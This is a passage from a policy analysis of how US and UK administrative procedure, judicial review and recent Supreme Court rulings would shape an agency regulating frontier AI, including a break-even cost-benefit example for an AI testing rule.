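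Later evidence is more favorable to the SEC. Most of the largest US companies have since adopted similar nomination rights, usually under pressure from shareholders, but investors have almost never used them, so the expensive contests did not happen. But the voluntary versions often limit how many shareholders can combine to reach 3%, so the original rule might have led to more contests. Studies of share prices conflict on whether investors wanted the rule. Bo Becker, Daniel Bergstresser and Guhan Subramanian found that the companies most exposed to it lost value when the SEC suspended it, which suggests investors thought it useful. Ali Akyol, Wei Fen Lim and Patrick Verwijmeren found that shares fell when the rule became more likely.

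John Coates, a Harvard law professor, thinks this sort of disagreement is normal in finance. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), he examined six rules, including the Volcker Rule and higher capital requirements for banks, and concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable figures for them, because finance affects the whole economy, people change their behaviour in response to the rules, and relationships in past data break down. To value a capital requirement, an analyst has to estimate how likely a banking crisis is, how much extra capital reduces that likelihood and how much a crisis costs. Small changes in these guesses can reverse the answer. Coates calls the result "guesstimation" and sees it as judgement in disguise. He objects to courts making agencies put numbers on everything, though not to agencies thinking in terms of costs and benefits.

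Eric Posner and Glen Weyl replied that the costs of financial rules should be easier to estimate than those of most other rules, because financial data are plentiful and already in dollars. They added that a regulator who picks a capital requirement is making an estimate anyway and should show it. Environmental economists could not credibly value a life saved until agencies began asking them to.

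In AI, Posner and Weyl's first point mostly fails, since there is no price series for engineered epidemics. Their second point still holds, because an agency that orders $200 million of testing a year has judged that reducing the risk is worth at least that much, and the public should be able to see that judgement. But a court could find fault with almost any figure for an AI disaster, given that the judges in the SEC's case rejected figures about ordinary boardroom elections, which happen every year. The Supreme Court has been more forgiving. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, it told judges to be at their most deferential when reviewing an agency's predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge.

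### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US agencies to publish a second kind of impact analysis, an environmental impact statement, before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a pipeline. The statement describes effects and alternatives, but need not show that benefits exceed costs. An AI testing standard would probably not need one, but NEPA has the longest record of what happens when people can stop a project in court by challenging its analysis.

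The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the 1,276 environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter to Congress from law professors and other legal scholars, that the median fell to 2.2 years in 2024, 28% lower than in 2020. They credit recent reforms, including the two-year deadline that Congress set in 2023. That is plausible, but work on many of the statements finished in 2024 began before the deadline existed.

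Lawsuits can add to the wait. A 2024 memo by the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), whose majority wanted to cut NEPA back, puts the average lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. Two studies described in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) give quite different impressions of the delay to energy projects:

- The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, and litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.
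- Resources for the Future found that challengers sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed full statements. These projects took 53 months to start operating, against 38 months for the rest.

The first study covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, which are likely to be the longest. The second study's 15-month gap may be a better guide to the typical lawsuit, although projects that attract lawsuits are probably harder to build anyway. Neither figure measures what the public gained when a challenge exposed a real problem.

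On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court rejected the statement because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that judges now owe agencies substantial deference on how much a statement covers and in what detail. The federal energy regulator has since cited the ruling when it changed one of its own requirements for environmental analysis.

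The court in *Seven County* was much more deferential than the court that reviewed the SEC's analysis in 2011, although both applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. An AI safety agency would cite *Seven County* if a developer challenged the length or scope of its analysis. The developer could answer that the case is about NEPA, which requires an agency to provide information but doesn't dictate its decision. A statute that tells an agency to weigh economic effects requires more.

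### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress went further than the court with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. The act covers power lines, water permits, endangered species and much else. Joule Post sets out how it changes lawsuits over environmental reviews:

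| | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If the court finds the review flawed | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | It can only send the review back, and the project may continue |
| Who can sue | Anyone with a legally recognised injury | People who raised the issue in the comment period and allege direct harm |
| Early order to stop work | Available for a likely NEPA violation | Not available for a NEPA violation alone |

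The 150-day limit applies to lawsuits filed on or after the day of signing, and the commenting requirement applies to projects with comment periods after that day. Cases now go straight to the appeals court for the project's region. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this alone will produce faster results.

Section 1110 limits the remedies a court can order. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) quotes the November version, which allows a court only "to remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction". Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) confirms that the signed act limits courts' power to halt projects found to violate certain laws.

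Sankar, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argues that this makes NEPA nearly impossible to enforce. Another section restricts an agency's power to change a permit after issuing it, so even an honest second review might change nothing. Sankar also disputes the suggestion by some of the bill's supporters that opponents could still get a project stopped under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, Sankar says, so every NEPA case is already an APA case and the new limits apply to it.

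Camacho and colleagues object that the act lets a developer sue to force a quick approval but does not let a community get a court to pause a project that broke the law. They also fear that later governments will copy the act's limits in immigration, public health and consumer finance. Congress held no hearing on the bill, and the public had about two days to read a 494-page substitute before a key Senate vote. Vladeck (2026), in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, saw virtues in the bill but also objected to the rush.

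Geman (2026) reports in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* that business groups, many unions and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries still backed the act. Renewable energy companies particularly wanted its protection for permits already issued, because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. Critics say this protection puts projects above the law.

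The most careful criticism is Bookbinder's (2026) memo on the October version of the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*. Bookbinder thinks 150 days is enough time for anyone who followed the review, and admits that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits, since the agency would usually reach the same decision again. He is more worried about the commenting requirement, because until now a challenger could rely on an issue that somebody else had raised. He also expects agencies to put as little work as possible into reviews if a bad review can no longer endanger a project.

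In the ossification argument, McGarity blamed overlong explanations on the fear of losing in court. Bookbinder makes the reverse argument, expecting careless explanations once that fear is gone. Both could be right, and it will take several years of completed reviews to learn which effect is larger.

If Congress copied these limits into an AI statute, their effect would depend on what the agency had decided. A court that found a flaw in the analysis behind a testing standard could only remand it, so developers would have to keep testing while the agency corrected the analysis, and the public would stay protected. But if the flaw were in the safety assessment behind a licence, the same limit would keep a possibly dangerous model on the market. Congress could avoid this by allowing courts to suspend approvals but not safety requirements, although a developer facing a mistaken or vindictive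 requirement would then have to wait for relief. A commenting requirement would also suit AI badly, because some dangers of a model become known only after people have used it for months.

### A break-even estimate for an AI rule

When an agency cannot estimate a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the rule's costs. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this "break-even" analysis, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for counterterrorism rules. Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, proposed it in response to Coates.

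Take a rule that costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent one kind of catastrophe. It breaks even if:

**fall in the yearly probability of the catastrophe = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the catastrophe**

Laws on frontier AI commonly define a catastrophe as an event with about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Suppose one event does both. At an assumed $13 million per life, close to the values that federal departments use, the deaths count for $650 million and the total loss is $1.65 billion. The rule must then lower the yearly probability by $200 million ÷ $1.65 billion, or about 12 percentage points. Larger losses need much smaller reductions:

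| Loss from one catastrophe | Fall in yearly probability needed | Equivalent to preventing one every |
|---|---|---|
| $1.65 billion | 12 percentage points | 8 years |
| $10 billion | 2 percentage points | 50 years |
| $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points | 500 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 percentage points | 5,000 years |

The requirement in the first row is hard to meet. A rule that removed the danger completely would meet it only if such catastrophes were happening about once every eight years, and a rule that removed half the danger would need one every four years. An agency could not honestly justify a $200 million rule based only on disasters that barely meet the statutory definition. It would have to rely on larger disasters, a cheaper rule or other benefits. For instance, if the tests required by the rule also prevented $150 million a year in ordinary cybercrime, preventing catastrophes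 would have to account for only the remaining $50 million, and the required 12-point reduction would fall to 3 points.

The reduction in risk required for a $100 billion disaster looks much easier to achieve, but nobody could check whether a rule had achieved it. Experts might reasonably disagree about whether a testing standard lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.2 or 0.02 percentage points, and experience within a working lifetime would not settle it. The rule costs $200 million a year, so it would break even if the reduction were 0.2 points but return only $20 million a year if it were 0.02.

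A law that made the agency prove that benefits exceed costs would make it harder to adopt rules aimed at the rarest and largest disasters. Developers can document their costs fairly easily, while the benefit depends on a probability that nobody can verify. A court that followed *Corrosion Proof Fittings* would give little weight to a benefit the agency hadn't quantified, but developers could attack any number it supplied as guesswork. The same uncertainty could help the agency justify a bad rule. If it assumed a $1 trillion loss, the rule would have to reduce the probability of that loss by only 0.02 percentage points to justify the expense.

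Congress could instead require the agency to estimate the rule's cost, publish the break-even probability for several sizes of loss, and explain why it expects the rule to at least break even. A court could then check the cost figures, the arithmetic and the agency's answers to contrary evidence without demanding a precise probability. Developers could still win in court if the agency had ignored a cheaper test that worked equally well.

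## Court decisions and what agencies did after losing

A developer that failed to change a rule during the comment period could raise the same objections in court. How much this would constrain an AI safety agency depends on who may sue, whether the rule is in effect during the case, and what the agency can do if it loses.

### Who can sue, and whether the rule waits

A US court will hear a challenge to an agency's action only from someone whom the action has concretely harmed or soon will harm. A developer that must pay for safety tests easily qualifies, but people who think a rule is too weak often do not. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules on an abortion drug, because they did not prescribe it and could not show that the rules injured them. A biosecurity researcher who thought an AI regulator had licensed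 a dangerous model would have the same difficulty, since a slightly higher chance of disaster for everyone is hard to present as an injury to one person. An insurer that covers losses from cyberattacks might find it easier to show a concrete injury.

The default time limit for suing over a federal rule is six years. In *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this period begins only when the rule first harms the challenger, so a truck stop that opened in 2018 could challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI start-up could likewise challenge an old testing standard unless Congress had set a fixed deadline. Many regulatory statutes allow only 60 days from publication.

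Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a rule, so the challenger has to ask the court for a stay. The court considers who is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and what serves the public interest. This early decision can matter more than the final one. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants before any court had decided whether they were lawful, and they never took effect. By contrast, the EPA's mercury limits for power plants stayed in force during litigation, and by the time the agency lost in 2015, most plants had complied or were close to complying.

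A court can stay a rule because of a gap in the agency's explanation. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an air pollution rule because they found it likely that the EPA had failed to explain why its limits still made sense if many of the states they covered dropped out. An AI safety agency could therefore be unable to enforce a testing standard for a year or more because it answered one public comment poorly.

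### Airbags and the duty to explain

The *State Farm* case of 1983 concerned an agency that wanted to regulate less. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, known as "passive restraints" because they work without any action by the passenger. The department's car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

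NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The Reagan administration, worried about the struggling car industry, cancelled the requirement. NHTSA said it could no longer predict enough extra belt use to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

Insurers sued NHTSA and won. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Ins. Co*, applied the same arbitrary-and-capricious test to repealing a rule as to making one. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, but its explanation did not discuss that option. The car industry's lawyers argued against airbags in court, saying, for example, that they were difficult to fit in small cars. White refused to consider these arguments because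 the agency had not made them when it decided.

White's opinion still allowed an agency to decline to issue a safety standard, or to repeal one, because it seriously doubts that the standard works. The agency must explain the evidence it has and, usually, why it should act before looking for more. An AI safety agency will often have little evidence, so this would help it defend a cautious judgement. It would also help a later agency that wanted to repeal the testing standard because nobody could prove that the tests prevented disasters.

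All nine justices agreed about airbags, but four thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, added that the election of a new president is a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess a rule's costs and benefits.

The Transportation Department issued a new rule thirteen months after losing in court. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes the new rule as essentially the old standard, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. This time the Transportation Department discussed an airbags-only rule at length and rejected it, citing an estimated cost of $320 per car, public fears about airbags, and their uncertain effect on small children. An appeals court upheld the new rule. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law.

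The department abandoned the repeal because it had to explain it, which is a strong result for a test based only on an agency's reasons. But passive restraints reached all new cars about six years later than the 1977 rule required. NHTSA estimated in 1980 that full coverage would save 9,000 lives a year, though the carmakers' switch to detachable belts would have reduced the number saved even without a repeal.

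### From rules to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that court review had pushed NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, away from writing rules. Congress created the agency's programme in 1966 to make manufacturers design safer cars. Manufacturers then won some important cases on technical grounds. In 1972 a court accepted the idea of passive restraints but sent the standard back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court rejected parts of a standard for truck brakes because the agency had not shown that the new systems would be reliable on the road.

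Courts were much more willing to uphold recalls. A 1975 decision let NHTSA prove a defect by showing that a significant number of parts had failed in use, without proving why. Over the 1970s the agency wrote fewer ambitious standards and relied more on recalls. Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls were a poor substitute, because a recall comes after people have bought the car, many owners ignore it, and most crashes have nothing to do with defects. In a 2017 article they reported that NHTSA had gone back to writing rules, but mostly rules requiring equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

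The record of the passive restraint standard supports only part of this argument. White counted about 60 rulemaking notices for the standard, and politicians caused many of the reversals. In 1974 Congress banned a device that kept a car from starting until its seat belts were fastened, because drivers hated it. In 1976 one transportation secretary suspended the standard for fear of public resistance, and the next secretary restored it within months. Lawsuits probably made an already cautious NHTSA more cautious, but the agency would have struggled in the 1970s even without the courts.

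An AI safety agency could drift in the same direction. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model after someone has misused it is easier to defend than a testing standard, because the agency can point to the harm. But such an order would protect the public less well than a car recall does, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model.

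### What happens after a remand

Two older studies followed cases after the agency had lost. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) examined appeals court decisions from several years between 1965 and 1988. Challengers eventually won a major change in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. William Jordan (2000) looked only at rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had rejected as arbitrary and capricious between 1985 and 1995. Agencies still carried out their policies after about 80% of these losses.

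The figures are closer than they look. Schuck and Elliott's cases were mostly decisions about particular people or firms, where a challenger can win outright without changing any policy. An agency can also make a major change for a challenger and still achieve its broader aim.

Jordan's study is good evidence against the claim that losing in court usually ends a rule. But it covers only rules that agencies had finished, so it leaves out the standards NHTSA decided not to attempt. Jordan also counted a policy as a success even if the second attempt took a long time. Some agencies do give up after a loss. The EPA did not repair its asbestos ban, and the SEC did not repair its shareholder rule, though both rules fell outside Jordan's sample.

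For AI, how long an agency takes to restore a rule matters more than how often it succeeds. The Transportation Department needed thirteen months after *State Farm*, which was quick. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of software task that AI models can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time. An agency that won back its testing standard might by then need a different one.

A court that finds a rule flawed can leave it in force while the agency corrects it. In deciding whether to do so, the appeals court in Washington considers how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. A safety agency would have a good argument on disruption if developers were likely to release untested models before the agency could replace the rule.

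### Agencies that want to do less

*State Farm* also protects existing rules, and it repeatedly hindered the first Trump administration. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked about 250 challenges to that administration's regulatory actions. In more than three-quarters of them, the government lost or withdrew the action after being sued. Earlier administrations had won about 70% of their cases.

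The institute generally supports stronger regulation. Its count includes immigration and health policies as well as repeals of environmental rules, and it treats withdrawals as losses, which raises the total. The gap is still too large for these choices to explain. Many of the defeats came early, when agencies suspended rules without taking comments first, so the government could have avoided them by following ordinary procedure. Others came from weak explanations, such as when an agency repealed a rule and contradicted its earlier findings without explaining why they were wrong.

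Delay helped the challengers here. An agency that lost in the third year of a presidential term might not have time to redo the work before the next election, and the old rule usually stayed in force in the meantime. Slow procedures would therefore delay a new AI testing standard, but they would also make an existing one harder to remove.

This protection covers a rule's text much better than its application. A president who disliked the standard could leave it in place but cut inspectors and approve every licence, and courts seldom review a failure to act.

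### Who decides what the statute means

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may give weight to a careful and consistent agency view.

The best indication of how much *Loper Bright* could hurt agencies in court is a study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017) of more than 1,500 appeals court rulings on agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% when judges gave them no deference. The drop in agencies' win rate after *Loper Bright* is probably smaller than that gap, because judges may have set *Chevron* aside mostly in cases where they already thought the agency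 was wrong.

Congress can avoid much of the problem by drafting statutes carefully. Suppose a statute covers "models that pose a catastrophic risk". If the agency applied it to a small model trained on a larger model's output, a court would decide whether the phrase fits. If the statute instead covered "models that the agency determines pose a catastrophic risk, considering their tested abilities", the court would check whether the agency stayed within those words and reasoned sensibly. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to grant this discretion, and it did not change how much judges defer to agencies on facts and policy.

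Mark and Scher think an agency could not license AI models without a new law, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization for agency action on weighty matters. A president might try to use emergency powers instead, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2026 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2026) counts 127 statutes that grant them.

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes that route riskier. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs, which at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods, under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought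 an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

Only three justices, then, have endorsed that statement about emergencies, and the decision rested partly on Congress's special power over taxes. The 1977 law expressly lets the president block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so an order to keep a model from foreign buyers would be easier to defend under it than a general licensing system for American developers.

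Developers could also object on free speech grounds. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that a licensing system for releasing models could survive a challenge. They expect a system that classified AI research as secret to face much more legal difficulty. To stop someone from publishing research, the government would probably have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts have not settled how any of this applies to AI.

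### Fines and juries

An agency that can fine a developer through its own judges acts faster than one that must go to court, but the developer has to argue its case before the body that accused it. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the Constitution entitles the defendant to a jury. The dissenting justices warned that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

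The Court narrowed the effect in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone companies to pay a total of about $196 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld this penalty system 8 to 1 because the orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the commission's findings. In the meantime, the commission cannot charge interest or hold the unpaid order against the company.

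Congress could copy this design for AI. It could also let the developer choose between the agency's own hearing and a federal court, which the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision supports. Neither approach would be quick. News reports exposed the phone companies' practices in 2018, the commission issued its orders in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. The Justice Department has five years to bring a collection case, and a developer might have retired the model by then.

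*Jarkesy* is about money penalties, which courts have long treated as a matter for juries. Orders to stop an activity traditionally came from judges without juries, so the decision is less of a threat to an agency's power to suspend a model.

The phone companies' case also shows how much the jury requirement depends on the Justice Department, which can decline to sue because of other priorities even when the agency has found a violation. A president could protect a favoured developer from fines without publishing a decision that anyone could challenge. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits, but since June 2026 that would no longer protect the decision from the president's control.

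### What is left when the president can dismiss the regulator

In March 2025 the president dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which he alleged. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional because the commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, all of which are executive powers.

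An AI safety agency that set testing standards or licensed models would exercise the same powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The Supreme Court left open whether the rule covers bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a separate institute that tested models and published the results, while a different agency decided how to act on them. That protection would be less secure if the institute could force developers to hand over their models, since a court might see that as executing the law against private firms. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the history of central banking, which an AI regulator could not invoke.

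Roberts argued that independence makes an agency more dependent on Congress, rather than free of politics, and leaves voters unsure whom to blame. The history of the overruled precedent gives his argument some support. The case concerned William Humphrey, a trade commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt dismissed in 1933. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes Humphrey as a party loyalist with close ties to the timber industry, which the commission had recently investigated. Protection from dismissal can keep regulators in office even when the industry they oversee has captured them.

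Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave commissions broad powers on the understanding that the president would not control them. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, Gorsuch wrote, but not coordinated pressure from several. The agencies can still judge cases in-house, but now under the president's control. Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because a president could veto the attempt. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, raised a similar concern about decisions that depend on who "is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office".

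Gorsuch's remedy is for courts to limit what Congress can hand over to agencies, partly by reviving the rule that Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power. Caputo notes that the Court declined to revive that rule in 2025. If it changed course, Congress would have trouble drafting AI statutes. The clearest way to protect an agency's decisions after *Loper Bright* is to give the agency wide, express discretion, but Gorsuch would strike down that kind of grant. A detailed statute would be safer in court but would go out of date much sooner.

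*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act. A president can dismiss the head of an AI safety agency for refusing to weaken a testing standard, but the replacement still has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons that fit the evidence. The *State Farm* test is less effective against a politically motivated decision that also has a plausible technical reason, because judges seldom ask whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones.

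Some of the other safeguards that the Congressional Research Service lists could backfire. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But the president can now dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, as happened at the Federal Trade Commission. If that happened at an AI safety agency with such rules, the agency could not act at all. This would stop it from punishing a disfavoured developer, but it would also benefit any developer that wanted no regulation.

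Presidential control may also improve agencies' analysis. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) argues that independent agencies have tended to produce weaker analysis because they were largely exempt from White House review. Better analysis would help an AI safety agency in court.

### Re-hearing the case or checking its legality

American judges reviewing a rule mostly check the agency's reasoning. UK law allows two kinds of appeal against the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator. Both go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court.

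| | Full re-hearing | Legality review |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the tribunal | Was the regulator right? | Did the regulator act lawfully, fairly and rationally? |
| New evidence | Often | Seldom |
| If the company wins | The tribunal can make its own decision | The tribunal usually sends the decision back |
| Where UK law uses it | Findings that a firm broke competition law, and fines | Mergers, market investigations and most digital markets decisions |

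Full re-hearings can last for years. In December 2016 the CMA fined the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn about £90 million for overcharging the health service for an epilepsy drug. The tribunal set aside the main finding in June 2018 because the CMA had used the wrong test for an unfair price. After a further appeal, the CMA issued a new decision in 2022. In November 2024 the tribunal found fault with that decision too, but made its own finding against the companies and fined them nearly £70 million.

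Legality review is usually faster. The CMA ordered Meta to sell the image company Giphy in November 2021. The tribunal rejected nearly all of Meta's challenge in June 2022, and the CMA had corrected the remaining procedural fault by October. But even a narrow question can take months. In March 2023, Apple halted an investigation into mobile browsers by arguing that the CMA had opened it too late, and the CMA did not win its appeal until November.

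These are individual cases, not averages, and a finding of illegal pricing is harder to review than a merger. They also show little about which kind of appeal produces better decisions. The re-hearing in the Pfizer case exposed an error, but a legality review might also have caught a mistake about the legal test.

Parliament had to choose between legality review and full re-hearings when it gave the CMA new powers over the largest technology companies in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The government's original bill allowed only legality review, so that companies could not tie up each order in litigation while the market changed. Large technology companies and some MPs wanted full re-hearings, because the CMA would otherwise investigate, decide and punish with little outside check. In November 2023 the government compromised by allowing full re-hearings for fines,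 which can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The House of Lords voted to remove this concession, fearing that companies would use appeals against fines to reopen the underlying decisions, but the Commons restored it.

US law now requires something similar for different reasons. A jury must hear a contested fine from the beginning, while judges review a rule more narrowly. This split suits AI fairly well. A fine punishes past conduct, so the public is no more exposed to the model while a court re-hears the case, although a penalty that arrives years later deters less. If a full re-hearing suspended an order to withdraw a dangerous model, people could keep using the model in the meantime. If the order stayed in force, a developer with a safe model could win after a year, when the model had lost most of its commercial value, so even the developer might prefer a narrower review that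 finished in weeks.

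## Comparisons of rules made with a step skipped, shortened or moved

A clean test of a procedure would require it for randomly chosen rules and waive it for the rest. No government is known to have tried this. But agencies skip, shorten or postpone steps every year, and comparing those rules with ordinary ones is the nearest thing to an experiment. The main weakness is that agencies and legislators choose which rules to treat differently, so a difference in results may come from the kind of rule instead of the change in procedure.

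### Rules without prior notice

A US agency that skips notice and comment often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and invites comments afterwards. For uncontroversial matters, it may issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects.

GAO estimated in 2012 that agencies had published 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without prior notice from 2003 to 2010. In August 2026, it counted 128 such rules among the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, or 11%. Most of the apparent drop is because the new count covers only rules that agencies labelled interim or direct final, whereas GAO had found 109 different labels in the earlier period. The share of major rules that were interim final fell from about 15% to 10%.

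Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules in the newer count, and the military or foreign affairs exception for only 3. They relied on a separate statute for 53, sometimes alongside good cause. In the older sample, agencies described an emergency for only 19 of the 92 major rules that used the good cause exception. More often, a law had set a deadline too short for comments (36 rules) or dictated what the rule must contain (31).

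These rules are unusual in other ways too. About 70% of the major rules in the older sample paid out federal money, such as disaster aid or health care reimbursements, and few people object to being paid sooner. The EPA issued 30 major rules in those years and gave prior notice of every one. An AI testing standard would be much more like an EPA rule than a payment rule, so averages for interim final rules are a poor guide to it. A closer parallel is the interim final rule on offshore drilling safety that the Interior Department issued in 2010, a few months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

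### Comments that arrive afterwards

An interim final rule is supposed to postpone public comment, but for many rules the agency never finishes the process. The 2012 study found that agencies asked for comments on 77 major rules whose content they could still change. They published a follow-up to 51 and altered 31 of those, usually because of the comments. On air cargo screening, for example, the Department of Homeland Security dropped two requirements and lowered the rule's cost. Agencies published no follow-up to the other 26, including a health insurance rule that had drawn 4,627 comments.

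Agencies now almost always ask for comments on interim final rules. They did so for 115 of the 116 rules in the newer count, but followed up on only 52. The pattern is similar for rules of all sizes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites an analysis in which agencies never replaced 69% of interim final rules from the Obama administration and 82% of those from the first Trump administration.

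The 31 altered rules suggest that commenters often find something worth fixing. The true frequency may be lower, since an agency is more likely to reopen a rule that it already wants to change. A comment is also probably less useful once firms have spent money complying.

Interim final rules have also had weaker economic analysis. The Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research centre, gave a group of interim homeland security rules a quarter of the possible points for quality. Conover and Ellig found in *The Poor Quality of Affordable Care Act Regulations* that the analyses behind the 2010 interim health insurance rules tended to overstate benefits and understate costs, sometimes by billions of dollars.

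*Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis* (2014) attributes the weak analysis to a combination of very tight deadlines and rules that mattered a great deal to the president, so the missing comment period may not be the cause. GAO's 2026 figures fit that explanation. Agencies gave information on economic effects for 33% of the interim rules meant to relieve the effects of COVID-19, compared with 93% of interim rules issued before the pandemic and the same share of those issued after it. Agencies skipped prior notice for all of these rules, so the emergency probably explains most of the gap. However, GAO checked only whether the information was there, not how good it was.

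### How these rules fare in court

An agency that claims good cause needs evidence that a comment period would cause a specific harm. One appeals court upheld emergency safety rules that the Federal Aviation Administration issued after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. The same court had rejected an earlier emergency rule because the agency waited two years to issue it. Other judges have held that delays of six to eight months undermine a claim of urgency, but the Supreme Court accepted a two-month wait for a COVID-19 vaccination rule. An AI safety agency that learned of a dangerous capability in January would therefore have to act by about spring.

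Courts sometimes let an agency skip notice because the notice itself would cause harm. In the 1970s they let energy regulators impose price controls without warning, because sellers would have raised prices or held back oil during the comment period. They rejected the same argument for a rule on gas pipeline construction, since builders plan years ahead and could not easily rush. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would be closer to the price controls, because a developer can upload a finished model in hours. The agency would still need evidence that someone was likely to upload one.

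Relief for industry is a weaker reason to skip public comment. In 2012 an appeals court in Washington rejected an interim rule that the EPA had issued without comment to help an engine maker that could not meet a standard. The judges said nearly every new rule causes some firm economic hardship, so accepting hardship as a reason would let agencies skip comment whenever they liked.

An agency can get most of what it wants from an interim rule even if the rule is unlawful. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to extend deadlines for cutting methane leaks from oil and gas sites. Environmental groups sued, but the agency took comments and issued a final version in December, and the court then dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the interim rule had delayed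 compliance for months without any judge deciding whether it was lawful. A different panel let a similar case about steel plants continue and heard argument in May 2026.

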